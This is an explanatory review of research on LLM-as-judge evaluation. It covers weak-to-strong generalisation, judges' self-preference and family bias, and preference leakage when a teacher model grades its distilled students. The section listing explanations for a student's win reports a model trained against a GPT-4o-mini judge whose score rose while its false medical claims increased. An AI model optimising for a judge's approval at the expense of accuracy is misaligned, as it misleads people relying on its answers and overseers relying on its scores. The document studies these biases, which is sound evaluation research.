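The student may also begin with knowledge that its teacher lacks. Weak-to-strong generalisation is when a strong model learns from a weaker one's answers and surpasses it. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives the example of a crude teacher that labels any review containing "incredible" as positive and any containing "horrible" as negative, so it would mislabel "an incredible waste of time". A student that only counts words can learn this rule exactly and repeat the mistake. The mistake would be harder to learn for a student that already represents similar sentences in similar ways, because it would also have to label "a horrible waste of time" as positive, which contradicts the teacher's correct label.

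Lang and colleagues give formal conditions for this. The teacher's mistakes must lie close to many examples that it labels correctly, and the student must usually treat close neighbours alike. Their proof also assumes that the teacher is wrong less than half the time within each category. A teacher with a consistent misconception about a whole topic would meet neither requirement for teachers, and the student would probably learn the misconception.

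The possible gain is large in some idealised cases. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study simple two-layer networks and find conditions under which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's. Ignoring constants, a teacher error of 0.1 would become a student error of 0.01. They also find conditions under which the student doesn't improve. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) distinguishes two ways a student can improve on its teacher, by reducing error that comes from chance features of the teacher's training data and by reducing systematic error. When error from chance features dominates, a well-configured student can always reduce it.

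A student can beat its teacher without being a stronger model. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave teacher and student the same linear design and training method. The student beat the teacher only when the number of teacher-labelled examples was within a certain range. With too few examples it learned too little, and with too many it also learned the teacher's noise. More distillation data could therefore remove a student's lead. Some errors remain even in a favourable case. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) derives a bound in which the student reduces the teacher's errors on minor patterns but inherits its errors on the main ones.

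Ordinary distillation usually runs from a stronger model to a weaker one, so this mechanism seems less likely to explain a small chatbot beating GPT-4 than a new model beating an old one. Even when a weak teacher helps, the student's lead over it is not necessarily an achievement, because the student may have been better without that help. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, found that a teacher with 0.7 billion parameters could improve a student with 1.7 billion, provided the student also trained on real text. They measured the improvement against the same student trained without a teacher, which was already better than the teacher.

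### How a judge can prefer a student that is no more accurate

All of these mechanisms could raise a student's score on an answer key. A judge's score can rise without any of them. The following is an illustration with an invented judge, whose only standard is how likely the teacher would have been to write the answer. Its score is the natural logarithm of that probability, so a number closer to zero is better. Suppose the teacher gives three types of answer to a question, all equally correct:

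| Type of answer | Teacher's probability | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.6 | −0.511 |
| Less common | 0.3 | −1.204 |
| Rare | 0.1 | −2.303 |

The teacher samples from all three, so its average score is

$$0.6\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1=-0.898$$

A student that always gives the common type scores −0.511. In direct comparisons, it ties with the teacher whenever the teacher also gives that type, which happens 60% of the time, and wins the other 40%. With each tie counted as half a win, the student's win rate is 70%, although its answers are no more correct than the teacher's.

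The example assumes that the judge can track the teacher's probabilities and ignores everything else, including correctness. It also assumes that the student has learned to give the most common type of answer, the teacher answers at a temperature of 1, and length has no effect. At a temperature close to zero, the teacher would also give the most common type, and the student's lead would disappear. Experiments are needed to show whether real judges reward familiar text in this way.

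*Self-Improvement in Language Models* uses the same score to represent, in simplified form, how a language model might grade itself. It assumes that a model's most likely answer tends to be a good one. If so, a student that gives that answer more often really does improve, and the judge is right to score it higher. But the judge would score it higher even if the assumption were false.

In the earlier example, the student's accuracy rises from 70% to 100% on questions that the teacher usually gets right, and the invented judge gives it a 65% win rate against the teacher. On questions where the teacher's most common answer is wrong, the student's accuracy falls from 20% to zero, but its win rate is still 60%. The win rates alone don't show that the student improved on one set and got worse on the other.

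### Which way self-preference pushes

When the teacher is also the judge, its preference for its own text probably does not explain a student's win. That preference could help the student, which writes like the teacher, but the student's opponent is the teacher itself, whose text should resemble the judge's own at least as closely.

Suppose a teacher, its student and an unrelated model write equally good answers, and the teacher is the judge. It adds 1 point to the score of its own answer, 0.6 to its student's and nothing to the unrelated model's. The student then beats the unrelated model by 0.6 points but loses to the teacher by 0.4. Preference leakage can therefore raise a student above unrelated models of the same quality, but it can raise the student above the teacher only if something else also helps the student. When a teacher acting as judge still prefers its student's answers, self-preference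 has probably reduced the student's winning margin.

Comparisons with human raters weakly support this. GPT-4 was less favourable than people were to both Vicuna and WizardLM when they were compared with ChatGPT, but people and GPT-4 could disagree for other reasons.

The argument assumes that the teacher's answers resemble the judge's own text more than the student's answers do. This assumption fails when the judge rewards likely text, because the student gives the teacher's most likely answer more often than the teacher does. It can also fail when the judge is a relative of the teacher. OpenChat's student trained on text from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When its developers compared it with GPT-3.5, they prompted it to answer as GPT-4 would and used GPT-4 as the judge. The student's text may have been closer to GPT-4's than GPT-3.5's was, in which case self-preference would have helped the student.

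Otherwise, a student's win over its teacher needs a different explanation:

- **Greater accuracy.** The student may have improved through one of the mechanisms above, and the judge may have noticed.
- **Training on the judge's choices.** Xwin-LM's student practised producing what GPT-4 prefers, which GPT-4 had not done in the same way. Such practice can raise a score while accuracy falls. Rezaei and colleagues trained one model against the judge GPT-4o-mini, and its score on health questions rose from 23.5 to 32.9. By the end of training, the share of its medical claims that were false had gone from 30.5% to 45.1%, according to an audit that itself relied on a language model.
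- **Style bias.** The student's answers may be longer or better formatted than the teacher's.
- **Unequal settings.** The developers may have tuned the student's temperature and instructions for the test but left the teacher's at their defaults, or used an older version of the teacher.
- **Familiar prompts.** The test may resemble the student's training data, so the student does well there and worse elsewhere.
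- **Chance.** A small test can put the weaker model ahead.

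## Experiments on judges: do models favour their own text?

When a language model compares its own answers with another model's, it often picks its own more than other judges would. Some of this preference is justified because the judge's answers are sometimes better, and some comes from judges that can't tell right answers from wrong ones, whoever wrote them. Studies that try to remove both causes still find self-preference in some models and the reverse in others. There is also evidence that judges favour text they find predictable, so a teacher might favour its student's text.

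### Early experiments

Zheng and colleagues looked for self-preference in 2023 by comparing the win rates that model judges and people gave to six models. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. But the judges favoured some other models too, and the team concluded that it had too little data to say whether the self-preference was real. A controlled test is also hard to design, because rewriting an answer in another model's style can easily change its quality.

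Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model wrote summaries of news articles. Each model then compared one of its summaries with one by another model or a person, picking the better summary in one prompt and trying to identify its own in another. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Human annotators preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's in 57% of comparisons and to Llama 2's in 63%, but GPT-4 preferred its own by a much wider margin.

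To test whether recognising their own text causes models to prefer it, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. After 500 training examples, both models recognised them more than 90% of the time, and the better a model became at this, the more it preferred its own summaries. The same relationship held for models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as judging vowel counts. This fits the idea that recognition causes preference, but something else could cause both. For example, fine-tuning also made the models more confident in their choices, which could have pushed both the recognition and preference scores away from 50%. The researchers acknowledged that the correlation alone doesn't prove their hypothesis.

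The researchers also told the judges who had written each summary. When they swapped the names, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summary falsely labelled as their own, but on only one of the two sets of articles. Llama 2 showed no clear effect. Judges normally see no labels, so they would have to recognise their own text unaided, and it isn't clear that most can. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) cites two later studies that found no consistent self-recognition across ten models.

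### A preference for predictable text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed an explanation that doesn't require recognition. Judges may prefer text that they find predictable, and a model's own text tends to be predictable to it. The usual measure is perplexity. For an answer of $n$ tokens, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\right)$$

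where $p$ is the probability that the judge assigns to each token. If the judge gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. Less predictable text has a higher perplexity.

The team used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers from two unnamed models. Most of the six open models it tested as judges preferred the answer with lower perplexity, meaning the one more predictable to the judge, and four of them did so more strongly than people did. For a given difference in perplexity, most of the judges chose their own text about as often as other models' text, so authorship seemed to have little effect beyond that of predictability. But the test left out GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference of the judges in the study, because the team couldn't obtain its probabilities.

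### Separating bias from quality and error

The size of GPT-4's bias in that study depends heavily on the formula. Wataoka and colleagues define self-preference as

$$P(\text{judge picks its own}\mid\text{people prefer it})-P(\text{judge picks the other}\mid\text{people prefer the other})$$

GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one, which gives a bias of 0.520. But across all 2,238 comparisons, GPT-4 picked its own answer 89.9% of the time and people picked it 87.6% of the time, a difference of only 2.3 percentage points. The 0.520 figure depends on the 278 comparisons in which people preferred the other answer. Many of those may have been close, and even an unbiased judge would often disagree with a human vote in such cases.

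Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, avoided human votes by using maths, programming and factual questions with answer keys. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The team took the questions on which exactly one of the two answers was right and calculated two rates:

$$\text{legitimate share}=\frac{\text{times the judge picks its own right answer}}{\text{times the judge picks its own answer}}$$

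$$\text{harmful rate}=\frac{\text{times the judge picks its own wrong answer}}{\text{times its own answer is the wrong one}}$$

On maths, Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, had a legitimate share of 96.6%, so when it preferred its own answer, it was nearly always right to do so. Its harmful rate was 86%, meaning that in the few cases where it was wrong and the other model was right, it usually still preferred its own answer. Stronger models tended to have higher harmful rates, especially on maths and factual questions. Having the judge reason at length before giving a verdict lowered the rate.

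Favouritism may not explain the 86%. A judge that got a problem wrong may not know how to solve it, and may accept a wrong answer from anyone. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Their measure is the average of

$$s(\text{own wrong answer})-s(\text{another model's wrong answer})$$

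where $s$ is the probability that the judge votes for that answer over the same better one. The team repeated four earlier sets of experiments and found that 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared. What remained was statistically significant in only about half of the cases.

Qwen2.5-72B kept more of its self-preference than most models. On maths, it voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 54.1%, 20.0 points higher than for other models' wrong answers, though this rests on only 20 questions. In a repeat of the news-summary experiment, GPT-4 was instead 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for its own inferior summary than for another model's. However, GPT-5, a related model, had decided which summaries were inferior.

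The swap could also remove too much, because some of the replacement answers may come from the judge's own family. If the judge favours related models as well as itself, subtracting votes for those answers hides part of the preference.

Open-ended tasks have no answer key. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used the combined verdict of three unrelated models as a substitute, which they call the gold judgment. Their DBG score is the win rate a judge gives itself minus the win rate from the gold judgment:

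$$\text{DBG}=w_{\text{judge}}-w_{\text{gold}}$$

In a comparison with Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B gave itself a win rate of 52.3%, higher than the 50.0% Llama gave it but lower than the gold win rate of 54.5%. Qwen's DBG score, its self-assigned win rate minus the gold rate, was therefore −2.2 points, which does not indicate self-preference. Among Qwen models of different sizes, the smallest scored 41.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter model scored 2.1.

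This can be consistent with the finding that stronger models have higher harmful rates, because the DBG score averages over all questions and a strong model's answer is less often the worse one. The gold judgment is a rough standard. It matched human annotators' judgments on 74 of 100 pairs, and the three gold judges may share preferences that people lack.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to remove quality differences in advance. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers of 20 models to 100 prompts, and the team treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. The measure is

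$$\beta=\text{PIR}-\text{Null-PIR}$$

PIR is the share of equal pairs in which the judge picks its own answer in both orders. Null-PIR is the same share for a pre-chosen answer when the judge wrote neither. A model's score is its PIR minus its null-PIR. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, had the highest score, 0.307 (0.741 minus 0.434), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, −0.229.

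Subtracting Null-PIR corrects for judges whose verdict changes with the order of the answers, but not for a writing style that most judges like. Null-PIR includes each pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the pre-chosen one, so it equals half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. If LongCat has a widely liked style that the quality scores don't capture, it will get a positive score without favouring itself. A low score like Claude's could reflect a style that few judges like.

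An invented example shows how far these measures can disagree. A judge compares its own answers with another model's on 20 questions and never changes its verdict when the order changes:

| Type of question | Number | Judge picks its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the judge's answer is right | 10 | 9 |
| Only the other answer is right | 5 | 4 |
| Both are equally good | 5 | 2 |

On the five questions it got wrong, the judge also votes for another model's wrong answer four times out of five. Treating each vote as certain and the answer key as the gold judgment gives these results:

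| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate the judge gives itself | 15/20 | 75% |
| Difference in agreement (Wataoka and colleagues) | 9/10 − 1/5 | +70 points |
| Legitimate share (Chen, Wei and colleagues) | 9/13 | 69% |
| Harmful rate (Chen, Wei and colleagues) | 4/5 | 80% |
| DBG score (Chen, Wang and colleagues) | 75% − 62.5% | +12.5 points |
| Swapped wrong answers (Roytburg and colleagues) | 4/5 − 4/5 | 0 |
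| Equal-quality pairs (Yang and colleagues) | 2/5 − 1/2 | −10 points |

This judge is bad at spotting mistakes, which is enough to produce the 80% harmful rate and most of the positive DBG score. It doesn't favour its own mistakes over anyone else's. The swap gives the most relevant figure for whether the judge responds to its own text, but leaderboard readers need the DBG score, because the judge's win rate is 12.5 points too high whatever the reason.

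### Relatives of the judge and shared tastes

General appeal stops being a problem if the answers stay the same and only the judge changes. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, did this with four families of open models: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. Each family had a judge, and no judge graded its own text. The team measured how much more support a family's answers got from the judge in that family than from the other three:

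$$P(f,f)-\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j\neq f}P(j,f)$$

Here $P(j,f)$ is the average support that judge $j$ gives to family $f$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 0.620 and the other judges gave them 0.544, a lift of 7.6 points. Yi's lift was also 7.6 points, although all the judges rated its answers lower. A cruder comparison, between each judge's support for its own family and its support for the others, would have shown a 16-point bias for Qwen and almost none for Yi, because Qwen's answers were better.

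All four families had a positive lift, averaging 6.7 points (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4). Accounting for human verdicts on a sample of the answers didn't reduce the effect. The average may be too low, because 55.4% of verdicts changed with the order of the answers and the team counted those pairs as ties.

Predictability again explained much of the pattern statistically. On average, judges gave tokens in their own family's text about twice the probability they gave tokens in other text. When the team added predictability to its statistical model, the same-family effect fell by 61%. Predictability may not have caused the preference, though, because another feature of the text could have increased both.

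Some model families show the effect less clearly. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to models in their own family, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama 3 8B even scored itself too low. Llama also had the smallest lift in the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, at 3.4 points.

A judge may also like text by other models as much as its own. Żatuchin reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between descriptions of products, research papers and films, one written by a person and the other by one of the same five models. The analysis separates three things: how attractive each writer's text is to every judge ($a_i$), how much each judge leans towards model-written text in general ($b_j$), and any extra preference when judge and writer are the same model ($\gamma$):

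$$y_{ij}=\mu+a_i+b_j+\gamma[i=j]+e_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is how often judge $j$ chose writer $i$'s text over the person's, $\mu$ is a constant and $e_{ij}$ is random variation. The extra preference was 1.9 points over 21,828 valid trials, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so it could easily be zero. The shared taste was much larger. Every judge chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones at least 77% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed no special preference for each other's text, though one pair of related models is weak evidence. The experiment could probably have detected an effect of about 3.4 points but not a smaller one, and the judges never compared two models' texts.

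A ranking can stay almost the same when the judge changes. At the ELOQUENT lab, a set of shared tests for language models, systems wrote quiz questions about textbooks, lectures and other material. GPT-4.1-mini ranked questions written by its smaller relative GPT-4.1-nano first on all four criteria, ahead of those by human experts. Because the judge was so similar to the winner, Šindelář and Bojar (2025, *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab*) repeated the ranking with Google's Gemini-2.5-flash and got almost exactly the same result.

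A bias found only in GPT judges therefore can't explain the GPT system's lead. But the organisers had debugged that system on the test material, giving it an advantage, and a large gap in quality could hide a modest bias. Gemini could also share GPT's bias towards model-written text, which would help explain why the human experts lost. When the organisers corrected the rankings by hand on a small sample, the GPT system still came first on three of the four criteria, and the experts fell behind another entrant as well.

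### What this implies for a student's text

None of these studies isolates how a teacher grades its own student. If self-preference required a judge to recognise its own writing, a student would benefit only when its teacher mistook the student's text for its own. If judges instead favour predictable text, a benefit is more likely, because fine-tuning trains the student to produce text that its teacher could plausibly have written.

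The results for model families show that a judge can favour text it didn't write. The lift for a student such as Vicuna might be smaller or larger than 6.7 points. Such a student is built on another company's model, so it has less in common with its teacher than two models in one family do, but it trained directly on the teacher's answers.

Two experiments in *Beyond the Surface* are more relevant to students. In one, Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite two models' answers in a single style. Llama-3.1-8B's DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. This suggests that much of its self-preference was a response to style, which a student can copy from its teacher fairly easily.

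In the other experiment, they fine-tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model on the same 200,000 conversations written by ChatGPT, so both were students of one teacher. When each model compared its own answers with the other's, their DBG scores were 2.1 and 1.1 points. The versions that Meta and Alibaba had fine-tuned separately scored 6.1 and 7.6 points. Learning from the same teacher may have made each student's text more acceptable to the other, as preference leakage would require. But the training methods also differed, and the teacher wasn't the judge.

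A student can also score higher by sharing its teacher's mistakes. Roytburg and colleagues found that judges often accept wrong answers on questions they can't answer themselves, even when another model wrote them. If a student has learned a mistake from its teacher, it will give the same wrong answer the teacher would, and the teacher is likely to mark it as right. The student's score would then be too high compared with that of an unrelated model that made different mistakes. A test that swaps in another model's identical mistake would show no bias, because the teacher isn't favouring the student.

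These advantages mostly help a student against unrelated models, because the teacher's own text usually has them too. To measure how much they help, researchers would need to train copies of one base model on text from different teachers and have each teacher judge all the copies. The copies would then differ only in which teacher's text they had learned from.

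## Experiments on judges grading their own students

Li and colleagues had three models each teach a student and then grade all the students. On one benchmark, the teachers gave their own students win rates about 9 percentage points higher than the other judges did, though most of that gap came from one teacher, Gemini. The students were compared only with each other, so the result is much weaker evidence about whether a student beats its teacher than about how it ranks among other students. A later test with a Claude judge found no such favouritism, but its design could easily have missed it.

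### Three teachers and six students

Li and colleagues gave 30,000 prompts from an existing collection to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They then fine-tuned separate copies of two base models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each teacher's answers, which made six students. They used versions of the base models that their developers had not yet trained for conversation, because that training may already include text by other models.

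Students built on the same base model competed in pairs on AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions) and Arena-Hard (500 harder ones), and all three teachers (GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama) judged every pair. In one AlpacaEval pairing, the Mistral student taught by GPT-4o faced the Mistral student taught by Gemini. GPT-4o gave its own student a win rate of 55.1%, while Gemini gave that student 36.8%. Llama, which had taught neither, gave it 49.5%. All three judged the same answers, so the differences in win rate come from the judges.

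The paper's leakage score compares the two teachers' verdicts. With the terms simplified, it is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{o_1-r_1}{o_1+r_1}+\frac{o_2-r_2}{o_2+r_2}\right)$$

where $o_1$ is the win rate that the first student gets from its own teacher, $r_1$ is the win rate it gets from its rival's teacher, and $o_2$ and $r_2$ are the same for the second student. If each teacher gives its own student 60% and the other 40%, both fractions are 20/100 and the score is 20%. The GPT-4o and Gemini example works out at 18.4%.

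When the students are evenly matched and there are no ties, the score equals the gap between the two judges in percentage points. The score is larger than the gap when the students are mismatched. For example, if one teacher gives its student 95% and the other teacher gives that student 85%, the gap is 10 points but the score is 28%.

These are the scores averaged over both benchmarks, including a later set of runs with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

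| Pair of teachers | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Gemini and Claude | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| Llama and Claude | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The high scores are unlikely to be due to chance. Three repeats with the Mistral students gave nearly the same results, and the team also found leakage with Chinese training data and questions. The exact scores are less stable, since rewording the judges' instructions raised the GPT-4o and Gemini score for the Mistral students on Arena-Hard from 28.7% to 38.7%.

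Scores were generally higher on Arena-Hard than on AlpacaEval, and Li and colleagues suggest that harder questions may be the reason. The treatment of ties is probably a better explanation. AlpacaEval has no ties, but judges declared a tie in roughly a third of cases on Arena-Hard, and the leakage score counts only outright wins. The first version of the paper includes the full verdicts, and recalculating the scores from them with each tie as half a win lowers the 28.7% to 17.7%. Across the four comparisons between Gemini and either GPT-4o or Llama, the average on Arena-Hard falls from 26.1% to 16.8%, slightly below the 18.8% on AlpacaEval.

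### Which judges favour their students

A leakage score belongs to a pair of judges, so it can't show whether both favour their own students or only one does. The measure that Awuni and colleagues used for model families can separate them. Applied to the Mistral students on AlpacaEval, it compares each student's win rate from its own teacher with the average from the other two judges:

| Student's teacher | Win rate from own teacher | Average from the other two judges | Difference |
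|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.4% | 53.1% | 5.3 points |
| Gemini | 70.3% | 53.2% | 17.1 points |
| Llama | 39.6% | 34.6% | 5.0 points |

The average difference is 9.1 points, and the figure for the Qwen students is similar, at 9.4. Awuni and colleagues found a difference of 6.7 points for judges grading other models in their own family. Having taught a model therefore seems to affect a judge's grades at least as much as being in the same family, although the two experiments used different models and questions.

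Llama's 5-point difference is little sign that it favours its own student. The difference is positive only because Gemini gave that student 28.4%. GPT-4o gave it 40.8%, slightly more than Llama did. *Play Favorites* also found that Llama judges don't favour their own family.

Comparing judges with each other still leaves open who is right. Suppose GPT-4o prefers short answers and Gemini prefers detailed ones. Each will write that way, teach its student to write that way, and give the student a high grade for it. The leakage score would be high, yet neither standard is obviously wrong. To get an outside opinion, Li and colleagues had three annotators compare the Mistral students' answers to 100 of the AlpacaEval questions:

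| Win rate of | against | People | GPT-4o | Gemini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's student | Gemini's student | 53.0% | 58.4% | 40.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama's student | Gemini's student | 36.0% | 46.0% | 17.1% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o's student | Llama's student | 62.0% | 67.8% | 76.2% | 72.1% |

In the first row, both teachers scored their own students higher than people did, GPT-4o by 5.4 points and Gemini by 12.8. The standard error on the human figure is about 5 points, so GPT-4o's excess could be chance. In the second row, Gemini scored its own student 18.9 points higher than people did. The third row suggests that some of this gap came from Gemini scoring Llama's student low. Gemini had no student in that comparison, but it still scored Llama's student 14.2 points lower than people did.

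The third row also helps explain the near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama. GPT-4o gave Llama's student 32.2% of the wins, less than the 38.0% from people, and Llama gave it only 27.9%. These figures don't support the explanation in the first version of the paper, that GPT-4o's preference for Llama's style offsets its preference for its own student. The scores are low because Llama doesn't favour its own student, so they are weak evidence about whether GPT-4o does.

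### Closeness, training method and size

Li and colleagues varied the set-up for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. These are the leakage scores, again averaged over the two benchmarks:

| Set-up | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Each judge wrote its student's training text | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge wrote the text, answering new prompts | 22.3% |
| A student of the judge wrote the text, answering the same prompts again | 19.3% |
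| The judge is a close relative of the writer (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 8.9% |
| The judge is a more distant relative (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro) | 2.8% |
| The judge supplied preferences instead of text | 5.2% |
| The student only saw four examples of the judge's text in its prompt | −2.7% |

In the second and third rows, a teacher trained a Mistral student, the student's answers trained a fresh copy of Mistral, and the original teacher judged that copy. The effect remained almost as strong. A developer could therefore train a model on text from a small open model and use a large company's model as the judge without realising that the small model had learned from the judge.

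The figures for judges related to the teacher are more relevant to many of the published claims. A relative of their teacher judged Vicuna and WizardLM, so their cases are closer to the 8.9% and 2.8% rows than to the first. Xwin-LM is closer to the first row because GPT-4 both taught and judged it. The lowest figure may also partly reflect weaker judges. If GPT-3.5 Turbo grades more erratically than GPT-4o, its verdicts will split closer to 50-50 for every student, which lowers the score even if its preferences are the same.

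Preference training began with a Mistral model fine-tuned on text written by people. The model generated two answers to each prompt, the teacher picked one, and the team applied direct preference optimisation to the resulting pairs. The leakage score was only 5.2%, but the teacher's choices may still have had a large effect. If GPT-4o and Gemini mostly choose the same answers, training towards either model's choices will raise a student's grades from both, and the leakage score will hardly change. This could also have happened with Xwin-LM, which rose above two GPT-4 versions on AlpacaEval through this kind of training. GPT-4 and other model judges could have rated its answers equally highly, whether or not people would.

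The team also mixed each teacher's text with text by people or by various other models, so that the teacher supplied 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the total. Leakage rose steadily with the teacher's share, with no clear level below which it disappeared.

Smaller students tended to have higher leakage scores. Among Llama 3 students, the average fell from 26.8% with one billion parameters to 23.4% with eight billion. Qwen 3 students ranged from 31.8% for the smallest to about 25% for the three largest. Scores for Qwen 2.5 students followed a less regular pattern and peaked at 35.4% with three billion parameters. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly learn repeated features of the training text, such as its format, because they can't learn much of the rest. Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions, where an answer is usually right or wrong, and higher on writing and programming questions.

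### What the judges respond to

The judges did not seem able to identify their own students' answers. When Li and colleagues showed a judge one answer and asked whether its student had written it, accuracy was between 41.0% and 53.2%. When they showed it two answers and asked which was its student's, GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and Llama 29.8%. Guessing would give 50%. Llama's figure is far enough below this to suggest that its choices followed some difference between the texts, but that it usually attributed the wrong one to its student.

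A BERT classifier, a small and older kind of language model, was trained to identify which of the three students had written an answer. It was right 82.4% of the time, against 33% for guessing. The teachers had therefore given their students' writing recognisable traits, and a judge could respond to these without identifying their source.

To find out what that mark consists of, the team had another model, Qwen-3-8B, rewrite the answers while keeping their content. Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5 as judge because the older model was no longer available. For the GPT-4o and Gemini students, the leakage score was 17.5% with the original answers. Neutralising the style cut it to 9.0%, neutralising the format to 9.8%, and changing the wording to 11.2%. The effect was weaker for the Llama and Gemini students. Neutralising the style cut their score from 18.8% to 14.6%, and changing the wording cut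 it only to 18.2%.

These reductions suggest that judges respond partly to style, but they don't measure precisely how much. Any rewriting by one model makes the answers more alike and may also blur real differences in clarity or detail. The effects of the three changes must also overlap, because the reductions for GPT-4o and Gemini add up to more than the whole score.

### Correcting the judge

Li and colleagues tried to remove the bias from GPT-4 as a judge, this time on answers that people had already compared. Their measure, called error bias, is

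$$\frac{\text{GPT-4 wrongly picks the target's answer}}{\text{people prefer the other answer}}-\frac{\text{GPT-4 wrongly picks the other answer}}{\text{people prefer the target's answer}}$$

with each term a count of pairs. It is zero if GPT-4 errs equally often in both directions. The starting value was 17.8 points. Telling GPT-4 to be impartial left it at 18.3, paraphrasing gave 18.7, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 15.6. The best method, called contextual calibration, estimates the judge's bias on a separate set of similar cases and adjusts its verdicts accordingly. It reduced error bias to 7.3. It also needs suitable cases on which to estimate the bias, which testers may not have for a new student.

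The paper's main text says that one answer in each pair came from a student such as Vicuna or Alpaca. An appendix adds that the other came from GPT-4 itself, the "target". If the appendix is right, the starting value of 17.8 means that GPT-4 wrongly preferred its own answers more often than it wrongly preferred its students' answers. That bias would make it harder for a student to beat its teacher.

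No other experiment in the paper compares a student with its teacher; apart from a brief look at public leaderboards, they all compare students with each other. As with self-preference, much of the 9-point advantage should disappear when the student's opponent is its teacher. Li and colleagues could have checked this with the models they already had, by having GPT-4o and an unrelated judge compare GPT-4o's answers with its student's and seeing which judge picked the student's more often.

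### A Claude judge and more Claude data

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, October 2026) tested for favouritism in another way. The team was building a model to coach dental hygiene students. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 4,000 scenarios with feedback, and the team set aside 200 for testing. They fine-tuned two open models with eight billion parameters, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on 1,000, 2,000 or all 3,800 of the remaining examples, producing six student models with the same teacher.

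Five judges scored every student's feedback on seven qualities, including correctness, safety and relevance. One judge was Claude Sonnet 5.5, a close relative of the teacher, and another was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. DeShong and colleagues reasoned that if Claude favours Claude-taught students, it should become more generous relative to GPT as a student trains on more Claude text. For each quality and each base model they calculated

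$$(C_{3800}-G_{3800})-(C_{1000}-G_{1000})$$

where $C$ and $G$ are the average scores from Claude and GPT, and the subscript is the number of training examples. They would count a positive result as evidence of bias only if it appeared in both base models (or a negative one for hallucination, where a higher score is worse).

None of the seven qualities met this standard. Of the 14 results, three were clearly in the predicted direction, six were clearly in the opposite direction, and five were consistent with no change. On correctness, scored from 0 to 1, Claude's average was higher than GPT's by 0.059 for the Qwen student with the least data and by 0.168 for the one with the most. For Granite, the difference shrank from 0.200 to 0.148.

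This is limited evidence against preference leakage. The team acknowledges that the test can't detect a constant preference for Claude-taught students, because every student learned from Claude alone. A thousand examples may be enough to teach a model most of Claude's style, in which case the preference would already be at full strength in the smallest condition. Li and colleagues varied the teacher's share of the training text, but here that share was always 100%.

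Other features of the design could also hide or distort an effect:

- All the judges saw Claude's own feedback as a reference when they scored correctness and completeness. This may have led GPT to reward answers that resembled Claude's.
- GPT-6.1 Sol was an unusual standard of comparison. It flagged far more invented claims than the others, and no other judge agreed with about a third of its flags.
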